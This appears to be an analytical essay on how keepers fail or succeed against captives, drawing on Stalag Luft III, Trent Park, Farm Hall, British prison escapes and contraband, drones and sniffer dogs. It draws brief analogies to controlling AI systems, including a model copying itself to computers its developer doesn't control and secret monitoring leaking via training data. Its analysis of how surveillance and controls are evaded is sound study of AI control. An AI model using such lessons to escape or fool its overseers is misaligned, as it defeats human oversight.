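The guards themselves were a weakness. A German-speaking prisoner would invite a guard in for coffee and a cigarette. If the guard seemed corruptible, the prisoner would ask for something harmless, such as sketching materials. Later requests were more serious, and by then the prisoners could blackmail the guard for having broken the rules. Red Cross parcels made this easy, because they gave the prisoners more than their guards had of the goods that were scarce in wartime Germany. One corporal, according to the prosecutors, supplied two lamps and a radio valve for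 200 grams of coffee and a bar of chocolate. Another guard typed the prisoners' false documents. Even the technical head of the microphone system, a lance corporal called Bening, traded with the prisoners for cocoa and cigarettes.

### Captives who watched their keepers

The prisoners ran their own surveillance, called the duty pilot system. Two men watched the entrance at all times and recorded each German's name or description and when he came in and left. Signallers warned the workshops, and everyone hid what he was doing before the German arrived. In the North Compound alone, 150 men worked on tunnel security. From January to March 1944, two prisoners followed every ferret from the moment he entered, with one of them free to run ahead.

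The Germans knew about the log and could not stop it. The commandant once used it to charge two guards who had left duty early.

A keeper who depends on surprise inspections is in serious trouble if the prisoners get advance warning. In von Stengel's inspection game, the violator can see each inspection but gets caught if he breaks the rules while one is under way. The prisoners at Sagan had several minutes' warning and could stop in time, so guards could set out to inspect during a violation and still find nothing. More ferrets would have helped only if there had been too many for the prisoners to follow.

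The keepers' procedures also weakened in practice. Standing orders required guards to search every hut every two days, but they searched irregularly, usually towards the end of the month. At roll call the prisoners milled about and slipped from one group to another, so the guards counted some of them twice, and the Germans often accepted a false total or made one up. After the 1944 escape they added an extra roll call at unpredictable times. The Military Intelligence Service reports that the prisoners made the first count impossible, then lined up quietly when soldiers returned with machine guns. The Germans dropped the extra roll call a few days later anyway.

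Prisoners learned more from failed escapes than their guards did. A man caught on his first attempt usually spent ten days in the cells, and then the escape committee questioned him about his clothes, his papers and what had given him away. The Dutch pilot Bram van der Stok hid in a lavatory roof in March 1943 and was caught. In June he disguised himself as a German guard and tried to march a group of prisoners out for delousing, but he was caught when a real guard did not recognise him. He got home on his next attempt. The guards, meanwhile, kept changing, because many were men on rest from the Eastern Front.

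### What the microphones heard

The German prosecutors thought that the microphones had worked and that people had ignored what they picked up, although the prisoners believed their tunnel, Harry, had been too deep to detect. According to the charge sheet, two microphones outside the hut where Harry began had picked up loud noise constantly since May 1943. Searches found nothing, so the security staff blamed workers at a nearby coal dump, although the noise continued at night when nobody was working there. On 19 December 1943, the commandant had the whole system switched off so that it could be extended, explaining that prisoners didn't tunnel in winter. The prisoners reopened Harry on 10 January, and the system was still off when they escaped on 24 March.

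The prosecutors' account is probably too neat. They were trying to convict people, and a warning is easier to recognise in hindsight. The prisoners say Harry was sealed for most of the period from July 1943 to January 1944, so something else must have caused much of the noise that autumn. The prosecutors also say microphones led the Germans to Tom in September 1943, while the prisoners say a ferret found it while idly chipping at the floor.

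Still, the switch-off is not a matter of interpretation, and it left the keepers without their best instrument for the whole final stage of the digging. They also had other clues, because the camp administration kept telling the commandant how much property was disappearing. By April 1944 the missing items included 3,424 towels, 1,219 knives and 90 double beds. No one connected the missing wood with the noises and the sand. A keeper in this position needs someone with time to think about what the existing sensors have picked up, and Broili was doing three men's work. Such a keeper doesn't obviously need more sensors.

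Shortly before the escape, the Germans acted on their suspicions and transferred nineteen suspects, only six of whom had worked on the tunnels. The compound held about 2,500 men by January 1945 and probably fewer in early 1944. Even with 2,500 men, a random nineteen would have included four or five of the 600 workers, so by that measure the guards did little better than chance. They did remove some of the most important men, including chief engineer Wally Floody and the head of tunnel security, but deputies took over and finished the work.

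### The escape and its cost

The committee planned to send about 220 men through the tunnel called Harry on the night of 24 March 1944. Frozen boards jammed the exit for an hour and a half. Once it was open, the men found that the tunnel ended short of the trees and close to a watchtower, so they could leave only between patrols. An air raid cut the electricity that lit the tunnel, and part of the roof fell in. By the time a sentry noticed the escape, shortly before five in the morning, 76 men had got away. Bad luck had done more than the guards to keep the rest inside. The Germans could not find the entrance until one of their men crawled back through the tunnel and called to be let out.

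Outside the fence, police and soldiers acted as a second set of keepers, checking papers on trains and searching barns. Deep snow forced the men on foot onto the roads. The Germans recaptured 73 of the 76 escapers. Two Norwegians, Per Bergsland and Jens Müller, reached Sweden by ship, and van der Stok crossed occupied Europe to Spain. On Hitler's orders, the Gestapo murdered fifty of the recaptured men, including Bushell.

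The camp failed, while the wider system of containment mostly worked, at least if the aim was to stop trained airmen from returning to the war. The prisoners could not spend a year studying that wider system, and it caught 96% of those who reached it. But if the prisoners were partly trying to tie up German forces, they succeeded even though most of them were caught.

The murders also deterred the prisoners, which ten days in the cells had never done. Another tunnel was almost finished in the East Compound, but when the news arrived, only one of its diggers still wanted to go, and the senior British officer ruled out further attempts. Inspection theory predicts that severe penalties can make up for weak inspection. Here the penalty was a war crime, so a keeper who respects the rules of war cannot count on that kind of deterrence.

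### Colditz and the pooling of experts

Persistent escapers at Sagan risked transfer to Colditz, a castle in Saxony that the Germans used as a high-security camp for officers. Such transfers take the most dangerous men out of ordinary camps and let the keeper concentrate strong walls and good guards where they are most needed.

Gathering escape experts in one castle also lets them combine their skills. An escape might need a locksmith, a forger, a tailor and someone who speaks convincing German, and a man with only one of these skills may get nowhere alone. Twenty experts in one castle form 190 pairs who can teach each other, which they could not do from twenty separate camps. The planning committee at Sagan worked in much the same way. Its specialists in gates, fences and tunnels reviewed every scheme and pointed out flaws that its inventor had missed.

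Accounts of Colditz usually put the number of prisoners who got home at a little over thirty, though the total depends on who counts as having escaped from the castle. The two best-known tunnels at Sagan, a camp many times larger, got six men home. The comparison suggests that thick walls and extra attention at Colditz did not cancel out the prisoners' combined skill. It doesn't prove that holding skilled escapers together was a mistake, because the men were sent to Colditz for being good at escaping, and some would have got home from anywhere. Whether a keeper should gather expert captives in one building probably depends on whether they can talk to each other, since letting them meet every day gives up much of the benefit of having caught them.

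### Trent Park

British intelligence had a different problem, which was that captured German officers knew about U-boats, radar and rockets but were careful not to tell interrogators. The historian Helen Fry, writing for the Australian War Memorial in 2023, describes how the intelligence officer Thomas Kendrick got around this. He began in the Tower of London in September 1939 and soon moved to Trent Park, a country house on the edge of London. From 1942 the house was reserved for senior German officers, eventually including 59 generals.

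Kendrick's method took advantage of the prisoners' low opinion of the British. An interrogator would question a prisoner clumsily, and the prisoner would go back to his room and boast to his companions about what he had withheld. A microphone in the light fitting or fireplace picked up the conversation. The interrogator didn't have to know which secret mattered because the prisoner chose it for him, so in Ashby's terms the keeper had borrowed the captive's powers of selection.

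The generals got much gentler treatment. Their captors took them to restaurants and gave them a welfare officer called Lord Aberfeldy, who was really an intelligence officer with no title. There were microphones in the plant pots, the billiards table and the trees. Robert Citino, writing for HistoryNet in 2011, adds that cooperative prisoners steered the conversation towards useful subjects. He notes that the generals sometimes seemed to suspect that someone was listening but kept talking anyway. Two of the first to arrive, Ludwig Crüwell and Wilhelm von Thoma, disagreed so bitterly about Hitler that the others split into factions around them. Their arguments probably gave the listeners plenty to record.

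The listeners were about a hundred German-speaking refugees, mostly Jewish, who worked twelve-hour shifts. Unlike a British guard, they could follow slang, dialect and half-finished sentences. The work was divided, so no single person had to be a match for a German general. The listeners recorded the important passages on discs, colleagues transcribed and translated them, and specialists from the army, navy and air force analysed the results.

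Estimates of the output and its value vary. Fry counts nearly 75,000 transcripts from Kendrick's three sites, while the BBC's *The Nazi prisoners bugged by Germans*, which also relies on her, gives more than 100,000. Fry says the generals' conversations provided the first concrete proof of the German rocket programme at Peenemünde, which British bombers attacked in August 1943. She has also suggested that Britain might have lost the war without the bugging. That is much harder to support, because it requires knowing what commanders would have learned and done without it. The narrower claim, that the bugging produced information that interrogation did not, seems well founded.

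The operation depended on secrecy, and one talkative guard, like the officer who came to tea at Sagan, might have ended it. The listeners signed the Official Secrets Act, and most died before the files became public, without telling their families. The keepers also kept secrets from their own superiors. When Winston Churchill heard about the restaurant lunches, he ordered an end to the pampering. According to the BBC, the intelligence officers carried on and stopped telling him.

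Microphones thus helped the keepers far more at Trent Park than at Sagan, even though the Sagan system was technically impressive. The prisoners at Sagan knew about the system and planned around it. The keepers at Trent Park also had an easier task, because a conversation was still useful to them when they read it the next day, while a report that arrives after an escape is useless. An AI developer who wanted to copy Trent Park would have trouble keeping the monitoring secret, since published descriptions of monitoring methods may end up in later models' training data.

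### Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, to find out how close Germany had come to an atomic bomb. Nine of them had worked on Germany's nuclear project. Few captives have been so far ahead of the people listening to them. Max von Laue and Werner Heisenberg already had Nobel Prizes, and Otto Hahn learned during his stay that he had won one.

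Three days after they arrived, the physicist Kurt Diebner wondered aloud whether there were microphones in the house. In the published transcript of what the hidden microphones recorded, Heisenberg laughs and replies that the British are not as cunning as that, don't know the real Gestapo methods and are rather old-fashioned.

A British major, T. H. Rittner, led about eight listeners. They recorded on shellac-coated discs and transcribed and translated only what seemed technically or politically important, roughly a tenth of what they heard. Their 24 reports went to London and to General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme. The listeners had to recognise that a passage mattered, but they could leave judging what it meant to people with access to the scientists who had built the bomb.

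On 6 August the prisoners heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Several refused to believe it, and Heisenberg at first suggested that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms. In the discussion that followed, he greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. A careful interrogation might have established some of this, but under questioning the men would have had good reason to seem either more or less knowledgeable than they were. They didn't know anyone was listening, so they were unlikely to be faking their surprise.

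### What the transcripts prove

It was much easier to learn what the scientists knew than what they had wanted. People long disputed whether they had tried to build a bomb for Hitler or had deliberately held back. The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, did not settle the dispute as people had expected. Ryan Dahn explains why in *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022).

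The record is incomplete. The listeners reused the discs after transcribing them, so nobody can recover the other nine tenths or hear the tone of a remark. For most of the conversations, only the English translation survives. Rittner's staff had chosen passages to answer the question of what the Germans knew about bombs, and historians later wanted to use the same selection to answer a different question. Any filter between captive and keeper carries this risk, because the keeper can't recover what it discards if the question changes.

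The scientists also contradicted each other and sometimes themselves. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Erich Bagge called it absurd for him to say so, since it might be true of von Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Within two days of hearing about Hiroshima, the group agreed on a written statement that differed in places from what the microphones had recorded. Von Laue, the only one who had not worked on the project, later called this version the *Lesart*, or reading.

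Dahn shows how each camp then read the transcripts as support for the view it already held. In a 1993 book, Thomas Powers presented Heisenberg as having single-handedly denied Hitler the bomb. Paul Lawrence Rose used the same transcripts in 1998 to argue that Heisenberg was morally equivalent to the worst Nazis. Bagge and von Weizsäcker, both still alive, each said the transcripts confirmed what he had been saying since 1945. Many historians took a middle view, which Mark Walker had published before the release. He argued that German officials and scientists thought a bomb could not be ready in time for the war they expected, and that the scientists did not conspire to prevent one.

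Dahn thinks both sides were wrong to treat the transcripts as conclusive evidence, when they record ten frightened and compromised people working out what they had done. This seems right, and it limits what any keeper can expect to learn from listening in. The captives at Farm Hall spoke freely and articulately and were recorded for six months, yet their motives are still in dispute eighty years later. Their technical mistakes were clear almost at once because a physicist can check a claim about uranium, but there is no comparable test for a claim about what someone would have done in other circumstances.

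### The tunnels nobody filmed

Cases like these show how keepers succeed or fail. For instance, captives can turn surveillance against their keepers, and keepers can explain away a warning they receive. The cases are poor evidence of how often such things happen, because people write books and make films about the spectacular ones.

Sagan shows how misleading this can be. In the spring and summer of 1942, prisoners in the East Compound started between sixty and seventy tunnels, most of them shallow, and the Germans found nearly all of them. The prosecutors counted Harry as the hundredth tunnel at the camp. About four of the hundred got anyone past the fence. If each tunnel counts as one contest, the guards won 96% of them, which puts them about 550 points ahead of the prisoners on the Elo scale, yet they lost their jobs over Harry.

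That figure is an average, so it doesn't show how the prisoners improved. The men who dug Harry knew why dozens of earlier tunnels had failed, so a guard who relied on his 1942 record would have been badly overconfident by 1944. The evidence from bugged houses also has a selection problem, because historians know about Trent Park only because it worked and someone kept the files. If prisoners elsewhere guessed that their rooms were bugged and spent the war giving false information, their keepers may never have found out.

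## Prison records over decades: fewer escapes, more smuggling

Prison services have to count every escape, including the little-known ones. The published series for England and Wales does this back to 1995, so it is a better guide than wartime escapes to how often keepers fail. It starts just after two escapes that led the government to overhaul prison security. The first was from a unit whose staff thought escape was impossible.

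### The escape from Whitemoor

Whitemoor, a high-security prison in Cambridgeshire, opened in 1991. Its Special Secure Unit was a small prison inside the main one for the men the authorities considered most dangerous. The London Review of Books' *The Escape from Whitemoor Prison on Friday, 9 September 1994*, a review of the official report, gives the unit 26 staff for ten prisoners, with seven officers on duty on the evening of the escape. Ordinary prisons had roughly one member of staff for every one or two prisoners, according to Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament. Stalag Luft III had one for every fourteen. The unit also had closed-circuit cameras, and anyone escaping had to get past two fences and two walls more than five metres high.

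Six of the ten prisoners got past all four. Five belonged to the IRA, the paramilitary group then fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. They cut through the fence of the exercise yard, which had no alarm, and climbed the first wall with a home-made rope ladder. Cutting the second fence set off an alarm, but it rang in the main prison's control room, not in the unit. Four of the unit's officers were playing Scrabble and a fifth was reading. The other two were in the unit's own control room, one watching the camera screens and the other listening to a prisoner's telephone call.

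*Officers played Scrabble as prisoners fled* (Mills) reports that one man was already over the outer wall when the main control room rang the unit at about ten past eight. The prisoners had two guns, and they shot and wounded an officer who tried to pull down their rope. Staff and police soon caught four of them. A police helicopter with a heat-sensing camera found the last two about an hour and a half after the break-out. The video evidence was incomplete because staff had to start the recorders by hand once they noticed the escape, and Hansard (1997) shows that no recorder was taking pictures from one of the relevant cameras.

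### How concessions disabled the equipment

The home secretary, Michael Howard, asked Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of constabulary, to investigate. Woodcock found that the unit lacked some equipment, such as an X-ray machine and a metal-detecting portal, whose absence a later answer in Hansard confirms. But the staff had also made so many concessions to the prisoners that much of the unit's existing security was useless.

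The prisoners probably made their escape gear in the hobbies room, which had no camera. Officers could have looked in through the window, but after one prisoner complained about privacy, staff let the prisoners cover it with a sheet and later with net curtains. The prisoners also kept so many belongings that officers could not search the cells properly. One man had more than 300 items in 23 boxes, and after the escape police needed four days to search and log a single prisoner's property. Howard told Parliament that the prison's returns nevertheless recorded the searches as complete (Hansard, 1994).

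Visitors were another gap in security. Three days after the unit opened, the prisoners objected to the searching of their visitors and got their way. In 1992 the prison suspended compulsory rub-down searches, and officials and a minister then passed the question back and forth for 17 months. Woodcock never established how the guns got in, but he thought it might have been during this period.

*IRA escape a 'disaster waiting to happen'* (Mills, 1994) reports Woodcock's explanation of the staff's behaviour. They believed that the unit was escape-proof, so no single concession seemed to matter. They feared a riot like the one at Strangeways prison in Manchester, and they feared the prisoners themselves, since the IRA had shown in Northern Ireland that it would attack prison staff at home. Woodcock called the result conditioning. More officers would probably not have helped, because they would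 have had the same beliefs and fears, which the prisoners had partly created.

People responsible for checking the unit missed the problem too. The chief inspector of prisons visited Whitemoor in March 1994 and concluded that it had opened successfully. The governor thought he had visited the unit between three and six times from April to September. *Staff at Semtex prison knew of security failings* (Mills, 1994) reports that some senior staff knew something was wrong, because they learned a month before the escape that someone had smuggled three cameras and £500 into the unit.

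The unit's isolation may also have deprived the keepers of their best source of warnings. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *The Future of the Special Secure Units*, written before Woodcock reported, argues that most escapes fail because another prisoner tips off the staff. A prisoner on an ordinary wing can do this while collecting a newspaper or asking about a late visit, but in the unit ten men could see everyone who spoke to an officer. It suggests, though nobody can test this, that the six would not have got out of the main prison, because someone outside their control would have found out.

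### What the two reviews changed

Less than four months later, three men escaped from Parkhurst, a high-security prison on the Isle of Wight. Ward (1995), in *'Chapter of errors' led to Parkhurst escape*, describes how one of them had made a key, probably by copying an officer's from memory, while another had built a steel ladder out of goalposts. They stayed behind in the sports hall after exercise, and nobody noticed that only seven of the party of ten had come back. The staff who should have been watching the cameras were untrained and had other duties. The perimeter fence had no alarm, although people had been complaining about this for almost twenty years. The three had been gone for two and a half hours before the staff worked out who was missing.

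General Sir John Learmont, who was already reviewing security across the prison service, also investigated this escape. In the debate on his report (Hansard, 1995), the opposition's Jack Straw said Learmont had found that buried microphones would have made the escape impossible, and that Parkhurst could have used them despite its building works.

Howard accepted all 64 of Woodcock's recommendations. By Hansard (1999), the government had accepted 118 of Learmont's 127, some of them only in part. The main changes were these:

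- Prisons searched visitors and staff more strictly, using X-ray machines and metal detectors in the most secure units, and limited prisoners' property so that officers could search a cell.
- High-security prisons got more cameras, stronger fences with alarms, and better use of dogs.
- Prisoners who posed an exceptional risk normally had closed visits, with a barrier between them and their visitors.
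- Whitemoor's unit reopened in June 1995 with selected and specially trained staff, mandatory operating standards and clearer lines of responsibility.
- The prison service rewrote its security manual to separate what was compulsory from what was optional, and strengthened the independent audits that checked whether prisons complied.

The audits may have mattered most. Woodcock thought the service needed above all "to comply with its own written instructions", and a second rulebook would not have achieved that if prisons ignored it like the first. The changes mostly removed options that were useful to prisoners or made it harder for a tired or frightened officer to skip a step, and few required guards to outthink anyone.

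The government rejected Learmont's proposal to hold the most dangerous prisoners in one top-security prison. Straw, by then home secretary, said security in the existing high-security prisons had improved enough.

### Thirty years of escape figures

Escapes in 1995–96 were 59% lower than in 1994–95 and 79% lower than in 1992–93, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1996). The two reviews probably don't explain all of this fall. The percentages imply that escapes had already dropped by about half between 1992–93 and 1994–95, and Woodcock reported only in December 1994, so much of that early drop came before his recommendations could have had much effect.

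The fall continued for another fifteen years. The table combines the Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025) with the latest annual digest from His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS, 2026). An escape means breaking out of a closed prison or getting away from an escort, while an abscond means leaving an open prison, which has no physical barrier to overcome.

| Year to March | Escapes | Absconds |
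|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 125 | 956 |
| 2001 | 77 | 787 |
| 2006 | 28 | 709 |
| 2011 | 12 | 235 |
| 2016 | 13 | 105 |
| 2021 | 5 | 101 |
| 2025 | 12 | 57 |
| 2026 | 14 | 78 |

None of the 14 escapers in 2025–26 broke out of a prison. Three got away from prison service escorts and 11 from the contractors who drive prisoners to court and between prisons. The contractors made 589,420 journeys, or about 54,000 for each escape. It makes sense that the remaining escapes happen on the road and in places like hospitals, where keepers have guards and handcuffs but no perimeter wall.

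Prisoners in Category A, the highest security level, have escaped twice in 29 years, once in 2011–12 and once in 2012–13. The count starts after the escapes from Whitemoor and Parkhurst, which makes the record look slightly better, but two escapes is still very few.

These figures can't be converted into a measure of skill. If each contractor journey counted as a contest, the keepers would be about 1,900 Elo points ahead, but most prisoners in a van are not trying to escape. The tunnels at Sagan, by contrast, were all real attempts. The official English figures leave out failed attempts, so they can't show whether escapes are rare because security is strong or because few prisoners try.

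Woodcock concluded that the Whitemoor escape of September 1994 could have succeeded just as easily on any other day, so the unit's clean record until then was very weak evidence of its security. Similarly, in September 2023, Daniel Khalife, who was awaiting trial on spying charges, escaped from Wandsworth prison in London strapped underneath a food lorry. According to the Great Yarmouth Mercury, an audit afterwards found 81 points of failure, and the prison's cameras had not worked for more than a year. There were only nine escapes across the country that year.

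### Other explanations for the fall

Better security is only one possible reason for the decline, and the definition of an escape is another, less likely one. A prisoner whom staff recapture within 15 minutes counts as an escaper only if he commits an offence in that time, which lowers the total. But the ministry gives one definition for the whole series, so this rule could explain the trend only if recapture had become much faster.

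How the service classifies prisoners probably explains much of the fall in absconds. Prisoners can abscond only from open conditions, so the number will fall if the service sends fewer risky people there or has fewer open places, even if guards do nothing differently. Temporary release shows the same effect. After ministers tightened the rules between 2013 and 2015, releases fell from about 531,000 a year to 321,000, and breaches of release conditions fell from 370 to 162.

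A shortage of places in open prisons can't directly explain the fall in escapes, because the service counts escapes separately from absconding from open prisons. Classification might explain it if staff became better at identifying likely escapers and holding them in more secure prisons. That would be a real improvement by the keepers, though not in their ability to stop an escape in progress.

Some of the most capable prisoners also left. The IRA prisoners at Whitemoor had organised help outside and a strong reason to escape, and most IRA prisoners went free within about two years of the 1998 peace agreement in Northern Ireland. By 2004 Whitemoor's special unit held only four men. LCCSA's *Lack of inmates forces closure of high-security prison unit* (2004) reports that the prison service then downgraded their risk and closed the unit for lack of inmates. So prisoners' average ability may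 have stayed level while the ability of the most capable fell, which would have made the keepers' job easier.

None of these explanations can account for the whole decline. Escapes fell by almost 90% between 1995–96 and 2025–26 while the prison population grew considerably. It seems fair to give better security much of the credit, but not to put a number on its share.

### The American record

Escapes fell in the United States too. According to federal statistics cited by Slate, 14,305 people escaped from state prisons or went absent without leave in 1993, compared with 6,530 in 1998. The number of state prisoners rose from about 780,000 to 1.1 million in the same period, so the annual rate dropped from 1.8% to 0.6%.

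Most of these escapes involved no climbing. *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States* (Culp, 2005) found that 88.5% of escapes between 1988 and 1998 were from minimum-security sites. American counts also vary enormously with the definition of escape. Prison Legal News' *Prison Escapes and Killings Down* cites a survey of 49 prison systems that found 5,793 escapes in 1991, well under half the federal figure for 1993. Escapes are unlikely to have more than doubled in two years, since every other source shows them falling. The federal count includes prisoners who were absent without leave, which probably explains most of the difference.

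The systems in that survey that reported fewer escapes credited better classification of prisoners, more staff and training, and improved equipment. Seven systems reported more escapes, which they attributed to growing populations, particularly in open institutions. An American escape total therefore reflects how many prisoners a state holds in open institutions as well as how good its guards are.

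Most people who escape from American prisons and jails are soon caught. *Catch 'em if you can* (Peterson, 2024) compiled 610 escapes from public sources and found that more than 91% of the escapers were back in custody within a year, and very few stayed out for more than a few days. People who walked away from open sites were less likely to be caught than those who broke out of secure ones, and they stayed free longer. This may be because the police look harder for dangerous people. Public sources probably overrepresent escapes that made the news, so the true recapture rate for walk-aways could be lower. A keeper who can recapture escapers has a second line of defence, as the Germans did at Sagan. An AI developer may not have one if a model copies itself to computers the developer doesn't control.

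### What tighter security cost

A place in a special secure unit cost about £61,000 a year in 1996–97, compared with £33,000 in the high-security prisons that held other Category A prisoners (Hansard, 1997). In 1996 The Independent reported that ministers had not implemented Learmont's minimum security standards, apparently because doing so would have cost £2 billion.

Prisoners were also worse off, with fewer possessions, stricter visits and less home leave. Howard told Parliament that breaches of home leave conditions had fallen by 80%, largely because he had allowed far fewer people out. Learmont had recommended more home leave and televisions in cells, because prisoners with something to lose are easier to manage, but Howard refused both.

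Later evidence gives Learmont some support. A large Ministry of Justice study in 2018 found that greater use of temporary release in suitable cases was associated with a small but significant reduction in reoffending. In 2025–26 the service granted 404,005 temporary releases, and prisoners failed to return from 51 of them. A prison that refused all temporary releases would have a better security record, but its prisoners might well reoffend more.

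Supervising the keepers also takes up their time. The governor of Parkhurst spent about 50 hours a week on paperwork and two or three hours talking to staff and prisoners. Learmont's team estimated that head office sent a typical local prison 72,000 sheets of paper in 83 working days. A governor who spends the week reporting on his prison may have little time left to notice that only seven of ten prisoners have returned.

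### Prisoners released by mistake

In 2025–26 the prison and probation service released 192 prisoners who should have stayed in custody, nearly fourteen for every one who escaped. Staff had lost warrants, missed recall notices or miscalculated sentences. The total will probably be revised upward. The Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) put it at 179 in April, and late reports raised the previous year's total from 258 to 312.

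A prisoner needs no skill to be released by mistake. If he causes the mistake himself, for instance by pretending to be someone else, the prison service counts it as an escape. Dame Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, led a review after Hadush Kebatu was mistakenly released from Chelmsford prison. The Prison Reform Trust's summary of the causes includes a lack of resources, high staff turnover and the loss of people who knew how to calculate sentences. The government has told the UK Parliament it is putting £10 million towards AI-based tools to deal with the causes.

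The service improved its walls and searches for thirty years, but neither stops an officer from releasing a prisoner because of a paperwork error. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by giving a model a permission it was never supposed to have.

### Phones, drugs and what a find measures

Almost nobody escapes from these prisons, but they contain a lot of contraband. In 2025–26 staff found mobile phones in 11,916 incidents and drugs in 26,630. They recovered 15,375 phones, more than one for every six prisoners. Finds of all kinds reached 76,740, the highest number in the series, although a change in recording in 2022 makes older years hard to compare.

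These numbers depend on how hard staff look as well as how much prisoners smuggle. Suppose prisoners in one jail have 1,000 phones and officers find a tenth of them, or 100. The next year prisoners have only 750 phones, but officers search twice as effectively and find a fifth of them, or 150. Finds have risen by half even though there are a quarter fewer phones. The 2% fall in phone finds in 2025–26 could mean fewer phones, weaker searching or better hiding places.

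Escape figures don't have this weakness, since a missing prisoner usually shows up at the next roll call. So a keeper can look far more successful against escapes than smuggling partly because escapes are easier to count and respond to.

Random drug tests should be a better measure, because they don't depend on where officers decide to search. Prisons are supposed to test 5% of their prisoners each month, or 10% in small prisons. In 2025–26 only 82 prisons consistently did enough tests, so the service could not estimate how many prisoners use drugs. In 2017–18, the last year with a reliable figure, 21% of tests were positive. Results for the following two years are unusable because two new synthetic drugs were circulating that no prison's test could detect, so doing more tests would not have found them.

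Prisons can also make a smuggled phone useless instead of finding it. *FCC Approves Cellphone Jamming in State and Local Prisons* (Bosch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American communications regulator allowed state and local prisons to jam mobile phone signals if they first test for interference with other people's signals.

### Drones

The fall in escapes shows keepers closing a gap while prisoners' abilities stayed more or less fixed. A prisoner in 2025 can't climb better than one in 1995, so every alarm the prison service added stayed useful. Smuggling involves helpers outside the prison, and they have acquired much better equipment in the last few years.

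Prison staff in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in 2024–25, 43% more than the year before. Police recovered one drone near Wandsworth that was worth £6,000, could fly for 40 minutes and carried four loads at a time, according to the UK government's *Counter-drone efforts rise as prison sightings revealed* (2025). In the winter of 2024–25, one gang made dozens of deliveries of drugs, weapons and phones straight to cell windows. The judge who sentenced them said guards struggled to stop the deliveries even when they saw the drones, so better surveillance alone would not have solved the problem.

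Recorded drone incidents fell to 1,497 in 2025–26, still about a quarter more than in 2023–24. The figure has the same weakness as the count of finds, because an incident counts only if staff see the drone. The fall might reflect police operations or government-funded netting and reinforced windows, or staff may have seen a smaller share of the drones.

Keepers have responded mainly by blocking the windows. LBC's *Government to spend £35 million installing window grilles* reports a plan to install up to 13,000 steel grilles by spring 2027, at about £2,700 each. The cost of defence rises with the number of windows, while a gang can fly one £6,000 drone to any prison that is still unprotected. The Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026) says the government is also spending £6.5 million on research into new counter-drone tools.

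Slow action is part of the difficulty, as well as money. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found the prison service too slow to respond to changing threats, according to The Independent's *Prisons unable to keep up with crisis of drones delivering drugs*. The service had spent only 75% of a £100 million security budget between 2019 and 2022, and some prisons waited months for repairs to broken X-ray scanners. At Bullingdon prison in Oxfordshire, inspectors found in 2025 that weak physical security was letting drones deliver large quantities of drugs. When the inspectors returned in April 2026, repairs had not started, according to Professional Security's *Steel grilles for jail cell windows*.

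## Trained animals and animal enclosures: field trials and keepers' reports

Sergeant Wayne Conrad, who led the dog programme in California's prisons, complained to NDTV that prisoners "have 24 hours a day to figure out how to hide" smuggled phones. He couldn't say how long he would need to search every nook of one cell, but a dog that smells a phone goes straight to it.

The dog is much less intelligent than Conrad or the prisoner, but it helps because it has a sense that Conrad lacks and the task needs little else. It is also harder to corrupt than a guard. The prisoners at Sagan gave guards cocoa and then blackmailed them for taking it, which wouldn't work on a dog. Food can still distract a dog, however. *Cell Phone Detection Canines for Contraband Interdiction in Correctional Settings* (Shaffer, Russo and colleagues, 2024) reports that some prison handlers refuse to use food as a reward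 because cells and kitchens are full of it.

Dogs can't be bribed, so they would be well suited to checking guards. However, the California Office of the Inspector General's *CDCR Controlled Substances Contraband Interdiction Efforts Audit* (2023) found that no state prison used dogs to search staff or visitors, although the regulations allow it. According to the audit, an agreement with the officers' union excludes dogs from the more detailed staff searches.

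### What prison dogs have achieved

California's dog teams found 24,910 phones in 2017 and 2018, according to the state prison department's *K-9 expansion culminates with international visit, academy graduation* (CDCR, 2019). Besides having the usual weakness of contraband counts, this figure may overstate the dogs' contribution. Shaffer and Russo's team, who spoke to staff in ten states, point out that people search thoroughly after a dog alerts, so it is often unclear whether the dog or the searchers found the phone. They conclude that little is known about how well these programmes work, although as many as 80% of states reportedly have one.

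The best evidence on results comes from a trial that began at 11 California prisons in 2014. The California Policy Lab's *The Effects of California's Enhanced Drug and Contraband Interdiction Program* reports that failures in random drug tests fell by 23% at the prisons with the intensive version of the programme. But those prisons got body scanners and cameras as well as dogs. A milder version, which had extra dogs but lacked some of this equipment, had no discernible impact. The dogs may have contributed to the 23% fall, but the trial can't show how much.

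Smugglers can also switch to a route that the dogs don't cover. When California suspended prison visits during the pandemic, recorded drug finds on visitors fell from 358 to 16 in a year, but finds in the mail rose from 432 to 1,334. Total recorded finds fell by less than 7%. The Office of the Inspector General warns that these records contain errors, but it found that the prisons did not regularly send dogs into their mail rooms.

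Dogs trained to find phones can become useless when prisons change what prisoners may own. The dogs respond to chemicals that coat circuit boards, so they also respond to the tablet computers that many prisons now issue. Some states have prisoners put their tablets in plain view before a search. Shaffer and colleagues report that Florida found its phone dogs ineffective once tablets arrived and ended the programme.

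### How often an alert is right

New South Wales gave its police wider powers to use drug dogs in public places in 2002 and had the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, monitor the first two years. The dogs indicated 10,211 times in 470 operations, and police found drugs after 26% of those indications, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Sniffer Dogs*. Most people caught had very small amounts of cannabis for personal use. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) questioned whether the state should keep the law, and its summary calls the dogs an ineffective tool for detecting drug dealers. The state expanded the powers instead. Police figures in AAP's *Renewed call to end festival drug dogs, strip searches* show a similar success rate, about 25%, over more than 94,000 searches from 2013 onwards.

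A dog can be fairly accurate and still produce figures like these. Suppose 2% of passers-by carry drugs, and the dog picks out 70% of the carriers and 4% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, that is 140 carriers and 392 others, so 26% of the people it picks out are carrying drugs. Searching only those people would find drugs about 13 times as often as searching at random. The true rates are unknown, because the Ombudsman's figures cover only people whom the dogs picked out, and some of those may have carried drugs earlier that day.

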